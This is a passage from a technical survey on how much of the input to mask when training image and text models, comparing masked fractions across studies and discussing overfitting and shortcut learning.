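The fraction can also rise during training. *An uncertainty-aware framework for data-efficient multi-view animal pose estimation* (2025) describes a transformer that locates an animal's body parts using images from several cameras. Its developers hid 10% of the patches in each image after 700 training steps and increased this steadily to 50% by step 5,000. They wanted the network to fill gaps in one view with information from the others. Hiding whole camera views instead made the loss jump and gave worse results. They did not compare the rising schedule with a constant fraction, so it is unclear how much the schedule itself helped.

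### Mixing patches before masking

A diffusion transformer learns to generate images by removing noise from noisy ones. An alignment loss can speed up its training by pushing its internal features towards those that a pretrained vision network computes for the clean image. In *MaskAlign*, Pang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest gradients from this loss kept falling on the same positions, with some positions among the strongest about 21 times as often as others. They suspected that the generator was learning to copy clean features in a way that did not help it remove noise. They call this a shortcut, although it is not a cue that predicts a label.

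They hid random patches during training and computed the losses only on the visible ones. Before masking, two additional transformer layers let every patch gather information from the others, so the visible patches already carried some of what the mask removed. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower values being better. After 400,000 training steps, the fractions compared as follows:

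| Masked fraction | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.52 |
| 25% | 2.84 |
| 50% | 3.15 |
| 75% | 5.82 |

In a longer run of 600,000 steps, they removed each component separately. FID was 3.01 with neither mixing nor masking, 3.54 with masking alone, 3.20 with mixing alone and 2.67 with both. So masking alone did harm, as it did in the classifiers of Heo and colleagues, and mixing alone didn't help either. The number of mixing layers also mattered. One layer gave an FID of 3.23 and three gave 3.02, compared with 2.84 for two at 400,000 steps.

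Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Stretching Each Dollar*, had earlier used mixing to make heavy masking workable, hiding 75% of the patches to train an image generator cheaply. In a small test set-up, two generators trained with plain masking had FIDs of 15.9 and 19.6, while one with a four-layer mixer had an FID of 8.8 before any tuning.

They also compared masking with training a smaller network on whole pictures, another way to save computation. With the same amount of computation, the results at 50% and 75% masking were close, with masking ahead on at least two of three quality measures. At 87.5%, where only 32 of 256 patches remain, the smaller network had a better FID and did about as well or better on the other two measures.

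### What the remedies do to a shortcut

All of these remedies work against underfitting by giving the network more of the input. That can also bring back the shortcut.

In the two-cue model of Lin and colleagues, with a shortcut that is always right in training, intact training left weights of 0.8 on the shortcut and 0.2 on the true cue. Both weights settle at 0.57 with a second pass in which the mask hides each cue half of the time, or with a masked fraction that varies among 0, 25, 50 and 75%. Either remedy removes the shortcut's advantage, so a misleading shortcut gives an output of 0 instead of −0.6. The output on intact inputs is 1.14, closer to the correct value of 1 than the 1.33 that a constant 50% mask gives. However, the weights even out more slowly than under the constant mask.

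Mixing before masking is less suitable for reducing shortcut learning, because the mixing layers can copy a watermark's content into neighbouring patches, and hiding the watermark afterwards then no longer removes it. In the extreme case, the visible patches contain everything, and the mask has no effect on what the network can rely on. Mixing preserves true evidence and shortcuts alike. This was not a concern for Pang and colleagues, who wanted to preserve information. Their method also made each training step 11.6% faster, whereas a second pass makes training slower.

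Finishing on intact inputs takes the least compute of any addition to plain masking. Sehwag and colleagues trained for 250,000 steps with 75% of the patches hidden, then for 30,000 steps on whole pictures so that the network could adapt to full-length inputs. They later repeated both stages on larger pictures, for 50,000 and 5,000 steps. In their small set-up, this gave better pictures than training on intact inputs throughout with the same compute. They had no shortcut to avoid, though. A classifier could again learn to use the watermark during the last stage, so a long one could undo some of what masking achieved.

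An experiment on face recognition comes closer to testing these methods on a real shifted test set. In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish real faces from printed photos and replayed videos shown to a camera. Such a network can learn cues specific to one dataset's cameras or printers, so they trained it on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, holding out each of the four in turn. They set 30% of the patches (59 of 196) to zero.

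Error here is the average of the rates at which the network accepts fakes and rejects real faces. It was 3.97% with continued ordinary training. Adding a loss on masked copies with the true label raised it to 4.85%, and adding a matching loss instead raised it to 5.33%. Adding both gave 3.99%, about the same as without masking. The full method, which also predicts the features of the hidden patches, reached 3.74%.

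That gain came from a single test dataset, where the error fell from 4.17% to 2.50%. The error rose slightly on two others and did not change on the fourth. Yusuf and colleagues also used labelled examples from the dataset they were testing on to choose which version of each network to keep. They did not vary the masked fraction, so a lighter or heavier mask might have done better.

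## Sweeps over the masked fraction in text training

Researchers who vary the masked fraction in text mostly want to stop a model from memorising its training data. Few of them use a shifted test set, so their sweeps give more evidence about overfitting than about shortcuts.

### Mixed-language text

Xu, Bowen and Taheri came closest to testing a shortcut over a full range of masked fractions. In their main task, a model reads sentences that switch between English and another language, and labels each token as English, the other language, or neither, such as a web address. They trained models on Spanish-English sentences and tested them on both Spanish-English and Nepali-English. A model can do well on the first test by learning a list of Spanish words, but that list doesn't help on the second. In another task, the model judges whether a Spanish-English sentence is positive, negative or neutral.

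The table gives F1 scores in percent for mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B (about 0.5 billion weights) and TinyLlama-1.1B (about 1.1 billion). F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds.

| Test and model | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali-English, mBERT | 73.9 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
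| Nepali-English, Qwen | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| Nepali-English, TinyLlama | 80.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Sentiment, mBERT | 51.0 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 53.3 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 49.2 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| Sentiment, TinyLlama | 52.0 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 50.3 | 46.2 | 43.1 |

The table omits the Spanish-English labelling scores because they barely changed with the masked fraction. Each model's best and worst scores were less than 0.7 points apart.

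Across the three models and three tests, masking 10% of tokens gave the best score in five of nine cases, including one tie with 20%, the fraction that worked best for MiMu. Masking 50% gave lower scores than no masking in six of the nine cases.

Masking improved mBERT by up to 2 points and TinyLlama by up to 3 on Nepali-English, but by only up to 0.1 and 0.2 points on Spanish-English. This difference would be expected if masking made the models rely less on particular Spanish words, but Xu and colleagues did not measure that reliance. The gain could instead come from a more general resistance to unfamiliar text, since Spanish words are missing from the Nepali-English test and don't point to wrong answers there.

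Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate more masking. On Nepali-English, TinyLlama did best with 30% masking and mBERT, the smallest of the three models, with 10%. But Qwen, half the size of TinyLlama, did best with 50%, and on sentiment, mBERT did best with 50% while the two larger models did best with 10%. The models also differ in design and pretraining. mBERT reads a whole sentence at once and saw mask tokens throughout pretraining, while the other two were built to read from left to right and predict the next token.

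Chance may explain some of the peaks too. Xu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs, and some of the curves rise and fall without a pattern. Qwen scores 0.01 points higher on Nepali-English at 50% masking than at 30%. Differences this small across three models aren't enough evidence for a rule about model size.

Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, only got worse as Xu and colleagues masked more. They attribute this to the number of labels, 17. Another likely reason is that most of the evidence for a word's tag is the word itself. But a word's language is often the same as its neighbours', so a model can infer it from context when the word is masked. They left tagging out of their main results, so their advice to mask 10% by default is based on tasks where masking helped.

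Heo and colleagues tested only one masking fraction on text, 15% of the tokens, because BERT's pretraining uses it. They fine-tuned BERT with their second pass on a masked copy. On eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of text-classification tests, the average score rose from 80.9 to 81.6 for the base model and from 84.4 to 84.7 for the large one. Most of the gain came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the base model's score rose from 54.7 to 58.3. On the other seven tasks, the average gain was 0.3 points for the base model and almost zero for the large one.

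They didn't compare this with plain masking, which had done so much damage on images. The GLUE scores measure only ordinary accuracy, but since MNLI is one of the eight tasks, they could have run the same models on HANS to see whether masking made them rely less on word overlap.

### Many passes over the same text

A language model that reads the same text many times begins to memorise it, and its predictions on new text get worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far corrupting the input delays this. They trained models with 150 million weights for at least 100 passes over 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the usual amount for a model of that size. In each pass they replaced a random share of the input tokens, either with a mask token or with tokens drawn at random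 from the vocabulary, and the model still had to predict the original text. The table gives the lowest loss each model reached on new text.

| Input tokens replaced | Lowest loss | Reached at epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15%, mask token | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30%, mask token | 3.923 | 40 |
| 5%, random tokens | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15%, random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30%, random tokens | 3.865 | 44 |

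The loss is the average negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so the 0.07 gap between the two methods at 15% means that random replacement led to probabilities about 7% higher on average.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues call 5% too weak to work by itself, although 5% random replacement did as well as 15% masking. At 30%, both methods delayed overfitting further but reached a slightly higher loss than at 15%. Heavier corruption makes the text harder to memorise and to learn from.

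The best fraction depended on the rest of the training recipe. Reversing half of the training sequences gave a loss of 3.910 on its own. Adding 5% random replacement lowered this to 3.877 and adding 15% lowered it to 3.887, while adding 15% masking raised it to 3.963. When the model also sometimes had to predict a token further ahead than the next one, 5% replacement gave 3.805 and 15% gave 3.879. Choosing the fraction from a sweep over replacement alone would have given 15%, which is too high for the best full recipe.

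In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 0.6 billion weights for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. With ordinary training, the loss on new text began to rise after about 28 epochs. Hiding 10% of the input tokens did not fully prevent this, but hiding 30% or 50% did. The best long-run results came from hiding a new randomly drawn fraction between 0 and 100% for each sequence, which hides half of the tokens on average. With this method, the loss was higher at first but then fell faster than with the others.

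Dropout still prevented overfitting better than hiding tokens did. Gao and colleagues also report that average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.8% with ordinary training, 48.0% with the varying masked fraction, and 51.3% with every token visible and dropout of 10% of the hidden units in the network's feed-forward layers.

Both pretraining studies measure overfitting, and neither tests for shortcuts. Dropout of hidden units could therefore beat token masking on these benchmarks and still do less to discourage a model from using a telltale word, because it leaves the word visible in every example.

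### Wrong tokens and visible gaps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why random tokens worked better than a mask token. One is that mask tokens create a mismatch between training and use, as they also do in image models. The other is that a mask token shows the model which positions to ignore, so it can learn to rely fully on every other token. A random token has no such mark, so the model has to check each token against the rest of the text and can't safely base a prediction on any single one. At a masked fraction of 15%, about one in seven of the tokens it reads is wrong.

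The wrong tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of about 150,000, so few of them can be plausible, although the paper describes them that way. A typical result would be something like "The judge was Tuesday by the actor".

An earlier experiment suggests that plausible substitutes are the worst kind. *Masked Thought* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older language model, on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It replaced 40% of the tokens in the solutions and left the problems intact. Accuracy was 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 46.7% with mask tokens and 47.1% with random tokens. The difference between mask and random tokens is about five of the 1,319 test problems.

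They also drew the substitutes from the model's own predictions. Substitutes close to the model's best guess gave 41% to 42%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, while nearly random ones gave 47%. A good guess keeps most of the meaning of the token it replaces, so it hides very little from the model. Any advantage of random tokens in pretraining therefore probably comes from the missing mark or the mismatch, and neither study separates the two.

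The two methods should work about equally well against a shortcut that consists of one telltale word. Both hide the word equally often. A random draw from 150,000 tokens almost never produces it, so whenever the model sees the word, it comes from the original text and is as good a cue as before.

### Hiding the predictable tokens

In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining existing language models on 20 million tokens of math text mixed with general text, repeating the math text dozens of times. The loss on easily predicted tokens soon fell to almost zero and stayed there, while the loss on hard ones fell and then rose again. Wang and colleagues therefore hide the easy tokens, which they consider redundant, and leave the hard ones visible.

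The method uses the original model to compute each token's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the token given the text before it. The half of the tokens with the lowest entropy can be hidden. At each training step, the method draws a probability between zero and a maximum and hides each of these tokens with that probability. The maximum starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve to 10%.

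That 10% is much larger than the masked fraction. The masking probability averages 5% at the end of the schedule and applies to half of the tokens, so only about 2.5% of the math input is masked.

Wang and colleagues hide inputs by replacing the embedding of each chosen token with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. (They first tried zeros, which made training unstable.) This differs from loss masking, although they write of reducing "redundant supervision". A model that reads from left to right uses each token first as a target to predict and then as context for predicting later tokens. Hiding the input removes only the context, so the model still trains on predicting the easy tokens.

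EKSFT, the loss-masking method of Liu and colleagues, instead removes the target and keeps the context. Its accuracy on the AIME problems was still 45.2% when it selected 30% of tokens on each of its two measures, but dropped abruptly at 40%.

Entropy guidance did slightly better than random masking. For Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy on five math tests was 44.5% with ordinary training, 44.8% with random masking and 45.5% with the full method. With two larger models, the full method beat random masking by 1.0 and 0.6 points. On code the two were level, at 33.0% and 32.9%, against 29.0% for ordinary training. If the random control applied the same probabilities to all tokens, it hid twice as many, so part of the gap could come from how many tokens were hidden rather than which ones.

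Wang and colleagues also varied the maximum probability, with these results for Qwen3-0.6B:

| Maximum probability | Math accuracy | Lowest loss on new text | Reached at epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.3% | 0.704 | 25 |
| 5% | 44.9% | 0.692 | 50 |
| 10% | 44.9% | 0.689 | 50 |
| 20% | 43.8% | 0.680 | 100 |
| 40% | 42.7% | 0.670 | over 125 |

The loss kept improving as the maximum masked fraction rose to 40%, but accuracy was best at 5% to 10%. A developer who chose the maximum by loss would have got a model less accurate than one trained without masking.

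The rising schedule did better than applying the maximum from the start. With the fixed maximum, the model learned more slowly than with ordinary training in the early epochs. With the rising schedule, it learned about as fast as with ordinary training at first and kept improving after the results of ordinary training began to decline. Early in training, the model hasn't seen the text often enough to memorise it, so hiding context slows learning and has little benefit. The developer needs a validation curve from ordinary training to know when to raise the maximum. In *Masked Thought*, a gradual rise also improved results at large masked fractions, while small fractions worked without it.

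This work concerns overfitting, and both design choices look less suitable for reducing shortcut learning. Models often learn a shortcut early. A schedule that begins near zero allows this, and the later masking then has to undo it. Lin and colleagues instead put the masked stage first. The entropy-based method would also never mask a rare telltale word, because such a word is hard to predict from the text before it and would have high entropy.

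### Masking the steps of a solution

Fine-tuning on worked solutions creates a shortcut. Every earlier step in a training solution is correct, so the model can predict the next step from the previous one and make little use of the problem statement. After training, the model generates the earlier steps itself, and they may contain errors.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested models on a problem in which ducks lay 16 eggs a day and their owner eats three. They gave each model the start of a solution, "16 eggs/day − n eggs/day", with n running from 0 to 9, and checked whether it still calculated 16 − 3. The model with ordinary fine-tuning did so in one case out of ten, presumably the one where n was 3. The model trained with mask tokens did so in four cases, and the one trained with random tokens in all ten. Random tokens had a clear advantage here, but this is a single problem.

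GSM-IC, a larger shifted test, adds irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems, so a model that has learned to use every number it sees will fail. Masking 40% of solution tokens raised accuracy on GSM-IC from 48.0% to 59.2% for Llama-2-7B and from 58.8% to 69.1% for Llama-2-13B. The gains on ordinary GSM8K problems were only 5.5 and 3.5 points. Training the 7B model on extra solutions it had generated itself gave almost the same gain on GSM8K (6.0 points) but only 4.2 points on GSM-IC, so general improvement in math doesn't explain the whole effect of masking.

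The best fraction depended on the text. Varying it made little difference on GSM8K, whose solutions contain few formulas. On MATH, a set of competition problems with dense formulas, Chen, Wang and colleagues used 10% or 20%. They report that masking parts of the problem did not help. In one comparison, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.6% to 36.3% when they masked 20% of the problem's tokens and to 30.6% when they masked 60%. A number in a problem often appears only once, so a model that cannot see it has to guess the answer. They ran their sweep over solution tokens on GSM8K and not on GSM-IC, so it is unclear whether the fraction that best removes the shortcut also gives the best ordinary accuracy.

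*Hide to See* (2026) trains a small model that reads images and text to reproduce a larger model's reasoning, while hiding parts of the reasoning written so far so that the small model has to look at the image. Hiding the parts that received the most attention gave an average score of 47.3, against 42.7 for random parts and 37.3 for those that received the least. The best setting hid parts that together accounted for 30% to 50% of the attention, which is not the same as 30% to 50% of the tokens.

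*CASE* (2026) hides between 0 and 100% of the question's tokens while a model is answering, so that the model must base its answer on its written reasoning. Moderate masking improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and hiding the whole question lowered it. The sweep provides no evidence about masking during training.

Hiding steps can also create a shortcut. *ClozeMath* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that defines a variable b and later states "4*b=24". If the mask hides the definition, the model must still predict the later equation and can only learn a spurious link to whatever remains visible. Masking had the same effect in the linear model with the 90% shortcut.

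Pham and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B, a stronger model than Llama-2, on GSM8K. Accuracy was 70.2% with masked solution tokens and 71.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. The sampling error on this test is about 1.3 points, so masking made no clear difference. Their own method, which hides whole equations and trains the model to fill them in, reached 74.2%. Hiding randomly chosen passages instead gave 71.2%.

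Pham and colleagues also tested on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and, in harder versions, adds one or two conditions. With DeepSeek-Math, filling in equations beat random masking by 2.6 points on the changed problems and by 5.0 points with one added condition, but the methods were level with two added conditions. They give no GSM-Symbolic scores for ordinary fine-tuning, so these results can't show whether random masking made the newer model more or less robust.

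## Why masked pretraining hides more of an image than of a text

Heavy masking usually did harm in supervised training, on images as well as text, but it can work in masked pretraining on images. BERT hides 15% of its tokens, while the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues hides 75% of its patches. Masking 75% of patches in supervised training lowered the accuracy of Heo and colleagues' ViT-B by ten points.

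Masked pretraining hides more of an image partly because the model can often predict the hidden content by copying from its surroundings. If a mask hides one patch of blue sky and the patches around it are visible, the network can fill the gap with more blue and get a low loss without learning that the picture shows an airplane. Copying is a shortcut in a looser sense than the watermark, because it remains a correct way to fill the gap. But developers pretrain a model to get features that help with later tasks, and copying teaches it few of those.

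In *How Mask Matters*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) compared a network trained to restore masked patches with one trained to reproduce whole pictures. When nothing is masked, the network only has to pass its input through. The researchers then froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its features, a test called a linear probe. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 61.2% with masking and 17.4% without.

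Text also has local cues. In an example from *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a model can fill the gap after "Hong" with "Kong" without reading the rest of the sentence.

### The fractions developers use

The models that followed BERT, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, kept its 15% masking rate. According to Wettig and colleagues, the usual justification was that masking less gives the model too few words to learn from, while masking more leaves too little context to predict the masked ones.

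Current text encoders, which read a whole text at once and produce features for tasks such as classification and search, no longer use a common masking fraction. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025), a model for medical text, hides 30% of tokens. *EuroBERT* (2025) hides 50% for most of its pretraining and 10% in a final phase. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) hides 50%. In every batch, *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) hides 5% of the tokens in some sequences and 50% in others.

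Masking ratios for image models have stayed close to 75%. *WaveMAE* (Bernuzzi, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses 75% for satellite images, and the best masks in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) hide about 71% on average.

### Neighbouring patches repeat each other

The standard explanation for this gap is that images are more redundant than text. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes text as a sequence of discrete tokens and an image as a continuous, highly redundant array of pixels. For example, a network can largely work out a patch in a flat region from the patches next to it.

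Masking a few scattered patches does little to prevent this. Away from the edges, a patch has four side neighbours, and if the mask hides each patch with probability r, at least one neighbour stays visible with probability 1 − r⁴. That is 99.9% at r = 0.15, 94% at r = 0.5, 68% at r = 0.75 and 34% at r = 0.9. At the 15% BERT uses, almost every hidden patch has a visible neighbour to copy from. A word's neighbours are usually visible at that fraction too, but they don't resemble the word. If "judge" is hidden in "The judge was paid by the actor", thousands of nouns are possible, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to narrow them down.

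More redundant inputs need heavier masking, as we would expect if redundancy sets the best fraction. Developers of video models hide about 90% of the input, because consecutive frames are nearly the same. Hyperspectral cameras record dozens or hundreds of narrow colour bands, and neighbouring bands are even more alike. *A General Purpose Spectral Foundational Model for Both Proximal and Remote Sensing* (2025) tested different masking levels on hyperspectral images, keeping spatial masking at 75% and varying the masking across bands so that the total ranged from 91.25% to 98.75%. A total of 96.25% gave the best scores on two of three datasets, and 98.75% did on the third.

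Redundancy also varies within a picture. Patches that contain the edge of an object are hard to guess from their surroundings, and random masks miss many of them. Fu and colleagues therefore masked all of these patches as well as the randomly chosen ones. With the usual training target, this did not help. Accuracy on ImageNet was 81.4%, against 81.6% with random masks alone, and the score on a depth estimation test was 81.2%, against 81.4%. When the network also had to predict the position and direction of the edges, the depth score rose to 84.7%.

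Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Salience-Based Adaptive Masking*, vary the masked fraction from picture to picture. They suggest, for example, that a close-up of a bear can be masked heavily, while an airplane in the sky needs a lighter mask. They score each patch by how much it contributes to the features of the others, and mask more of a picture when more of its patches score highly. They also found that the accuracy of masked autoencoders depends strongly on the exact masked fraction when patches are hidden at random, and much less when high-scoring patches are hidden. They attribute this to light random masks often leaving all the important patches visible.

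### Patch size and blocks

The size of the holes depends on patch size as well as the masked fraction. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, a 2025 analysis of masked autoencoders, argues that the two together control the spatial scale of what the network learns. Its experiments suggest that raising either one generally shifts the learned features from local textures towards whole objects and scenes. Halving the patch size at the same masked fraction therefore makes the holes smaller and copying easier.

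A scattered mask is also less likely to hide all of a planted shortcut when patches are smaller. A watermark that fills four patches of 16×16 pixels fills sixteen patches of 8×8. When 75% of patches are masked, a scattered mask hides all four larger patches in 31% of draws but all sixteen smaller ones in about 1%.

Smaller patches can still be the better choice overall. Bernuzzi and colleagues report clear gains from smaller patches on all five of their satellite tasks, and attribute the gains to finer detail in the input. They did not test whether the smaller patches would have done better with more of the image masked.

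Block masking makes the holes larger without changing the patches. Lowe and colleagues tested it with a form of self-distillation that uses two copies of a network. The student copy receives only the visible patches, while the teacher copy receives the whole image and has weights that are a running average of the student's. A small additional network uses the student's output to predict the teacher's internal features at the hidden places. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a small classifier trained on the frozen network after 300 epochs of pretraining with different masks.

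| Mask | Patches visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 25% | 54.4% |
| Scattered, with structured noise | 25% | 57.6% |
| Everything outside a visible block | 20% | 69.5% |
| Cyclic blocks | 25% | 73.7% |
| Cyclic blocks | 30% | 74.0% |
| Four rectangles, as in an earlier method | 24% | 72.6% |
| Four rectangles, improved version | 29% | 74.4% |

All of these masks hide between 70% and 80% of the patches, yet accuracy differs by 20 points. Lowe and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. The features of neighbouring patches are highly correlated, especially in the deeper layers, so a hidden patch beside a visible one is easy to predict. When a scattered mask hides 75% of the patches, about 68% of the hidden patches touch a visible one along a side. If the visible quarter is instead a single 7×7 square in the middle of a 14×14 grid, 28 of the 147 hidden patches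 do, or 19%.

The shape of the mask mattered less when the network had to predict pixels. When Lowe and colleagues switched a masked autoencoder from scattered masks to rectangles, the score on the same test rose only from 65.1% to 66.0%, although a linear probe improved more, from 44.8% to 51.2%. The teacher's features probably make copying easier than pixels do, because the teacher has processed the whole picture, so its features for one patch contain information about the patches around it. Scattered masking at 75% therefore works well in masked autoencoders but not in every kind of masked pretraining.

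For text, the counterpart of a block is a span of consecutive words. Wettig and colleagues compared scattered masking with masks that hide whole spans, or groups of words that often occur together, such as "Hong Kong". Both alternatives did better than scattered masking at 15%, but scattered masking worked best at a higher fraction, where it could compete with them. If "Kong" is hidden, a scattered mask also hides "Hong" 15% of the time at r = 0.15 and 40% at r = 0.4, so heavier scattered masking hides the whole phrase more often.

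### Why an image mask can be too heavy

Redundancy explains why a light mask makes the task too easy. Zhang and colleagues offer a theory of why the best fraction also has an upper limit. They split each picture into a visible part and a hidden part. Suppose that two photographs of different cars have the same tyre in their hidden parts. The network has to produce the same tyre from two different visible parts, so training pulls its outputs for the two cars together. They proved a lower bound on the loss that makes this precise:

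reconstruction loss ≥ −½ · (average similarity of the outputs for such pairs) − ε + constant

Here ε is the error that the same kind of network makes when it reproduces an input with nothing hidden. If ε is small, a small loss requires similar outputs for the paired pictures. Contrastive learning, another way to train without labels, explicitly trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. In this account, masking does something similar implicitly, and can do it across different pictures.

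Heavier masking removes the details that distinguish one car from another, so more pictures of cars form such pairs. This helps a classifier because pictures of the same class end up with similar features. With 95% hidden, however, the remaining patches may no longer show that the picture contains a car. Cars then begin to pair with trucks and ships, and the classes mix. The bound that Zhang and colleagues derive for the later classification error has one term that shrinks as more pictures connect and another that grows with the chance that the visible part no longer reveals the class.

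To find the balance, they measured patch-by-patch distances between masked CIFAR-10 images and divided the average distance within a class by the average distance between classes. The ratio fell as they masked more, was lowest at 70%, and then rose. They consider this close to the 75% that works best for masked autoencoders. The agreement is suggestive, but they compared raw pixels in 32×32 images, without a trained network, and the error bound applies to a modified loss with an extra term that spreads the features out.

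The same argument is a reason to doubt that heavy masked pretraining weakens shortcuts. Two pictures of different animals on grass can share a hidden patch of grass, which also pushes the network to treat them alike. The watermark shared by cartons in ImageNet would have the same effect. This fits the benchmark of Li and colleagues, in which a masked autoencoder relied on the watermark for cartons almost as much as an ordinary vision transformer did.

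Bernuzzi and colleagues recently compared three masked fractions in pretraining. Their network splits satellite images into coarse and fine detail, and the mask hides the same places at every level of detail. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the network on five tasks, with five runs each. The first four tasks are measured by scores, where higher is better, and the last by error, where lower is better.

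| Task | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining marine pollution | 44.6 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Outlining burn scars | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Detecting new buildings | 49.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| Labelling land cover | 43.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Estimating biomass (error) | 123.1 | 122.8 | 123.2 |

They recommend 75%, which came first or second on every task, but the only clear difference was the low score for marine pollution at 60%. Scores for marine pollution and buildings varied by up to 2.5 points between runs, more than they differed between 75% and 90%. With 90% masked, the network saw about five of the picture's 49 positions and still did almost as well. The sweep shows that a broad range of masking fractions works for satellite pictures, and it gives little reason to prefer one exact value.

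### Hiding more and predicting more

Raising the masked fraction in ordinary masked pretraining hides more of the input from the model and also gives it more positions to predict. Wettig and colleagues use "corruption rate" for the share of the input that is hidden and "prediction rate" for the share that the model has to predict.

Wettig et al. (2022) separated the effects of the corruption rate (the share of tokens masked) and the prediction rate (the share of tokens the model is trained to predict) in BERT-style models. In one experiment, they masked 40% of the tokens but counted only half of those in the loss. In another, they made two copies of each sequence, masked a different 20% in each, and trained on both, so the model predicted 40% of the tokens with only 20% hidden at a time. Results improved with a higher prediction rate and got worse with a higher corruption rate. Raising both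 from 20% to 40% still helped because the gain from more predictions was larger than the loss from hiding more, which is why they found 40% better than the usual 15%.

Hiding 40% of tokens and predicting 20% did worse than hiding and predicting 20%, so hiding more showed no regularising benefit. The tests were ordinary benchmarks such as MNLI and question answering, so they don't directly measure the effect on HANS or any other shifted test set. Still, the result removes the main reason to treat a heavy pretraining mask as evidence that heavy masking makes models better.

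The models also learned from tasks they could barely do. Perplexity on the hidden tokens rose from 17.7 at 15% masking to 69.4 at 40% and 1,141 at 80%. Even the model trained at 80% masking learned a fair amount of grammar.

Newer work by Park and colleagues supports the view that the gain came from more predictions. They trained text encoders on trillions of tokens, until further training no longer improved the results on later tasks, so a heavier mask could no longer help by speeding up learning. The table gives results at four masked fractions for their model with 150 million weights. BEIR is a collection of search tasks.

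| Test | 6% hidden | 15% hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (classification) | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| BEIR (search) | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

Classification got steadily worse as more tokens were masked, and models with 380 million and 1.3 billion weights showed the same pattern. Training used 5 trillion tokens at a 6% masking rate, 2 trillion at 15% and 1 trillion at 30%, which comes to about 0.3 trillion predictions in each case. The main difference among these three rates was therefore how much of the context the mask hid.

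Earlier studies concluded that larger models do better when more tokens are masked. Park and colleagues attribute this to the models being trained on only 10 to 100 billion tokens, in which case a model learns more if it makes more predictions per token. The same effect may explain a result in *Clinical ModernBERT*, where lowering the masked fraction from 30% to 15% reduced accuracy on the masked tokens from 63.3% to 58.2%, even though the model had more context to predict from.

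Search improved with heavier masking, however, so no single fraction is best for text either. Models trained with heavier masks spread their features over more dimensions, which generally helps search, but Park and colleagues could not tell whether this caused the improvement. When they forced a model trained with a 6% mask to spread its features, search improved less than it did with a 50% mask, and classification got worse.

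Mixing masking fractions did not always combine their advantages. Drawing the fraction at random between 5% and 50% gave 88.0 on GLUE and 44.2 on BEIR, about the same as a constant 30%. By contrast, *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025) reports that random fractions from a suitable range can beat the best fixed one, so the benefit probably depends on the model and the range. Lowering the fraction from 50% to 6% during training, much as EuroBERT ends its training with a lighter mask, gave 88.8 and 43.9. Masking some sequences at 5% and others at 50%, with a separate final layer for each group to turn features into word predictions, worked better. It gave 89.4 and 45.1, close to the best score on each benchmark.

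In BERT, the same layers build features and guess the missing words. Dervishi and colleagues split these tasks, as a masked autoencoder does, so the main network processes only the visible tokens and a smaller one predicts the hidden tokens from its output. They also train on two copies of each sequence, with the second mask hiding exactly the tokens the first left visible. With half the tokens masked in each copy, the model predicts every token across the two, and it needs half as much training data to reach the same performance.

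With this design, heavy masking does little harm on text. The average GLUE score of a linear probe was 73.8 at 20% masking, 73.7 at 40%, 73.1 at 50% and 72.4 at 65%. So part of the gap between BERT's 15% and the masked autoencoder's 75% came from the design of the network. The heavier masks saved computation but did not improve the features. On images, heavy masking does improve the features, as we would expect if the network would otherwise copy from neighbouring patches.

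Given these results, the masking fraction used in pretraining is a limited guide to how much to mask when training a classifier. A classifier predicts one label per example however much of the input is masked, so masking more gives it no additional predictions to learn from. Masking more also removes information the classifier could use, so it helps only if it covers a shortcut or prevents memorisation.

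### Text and images under different objectives

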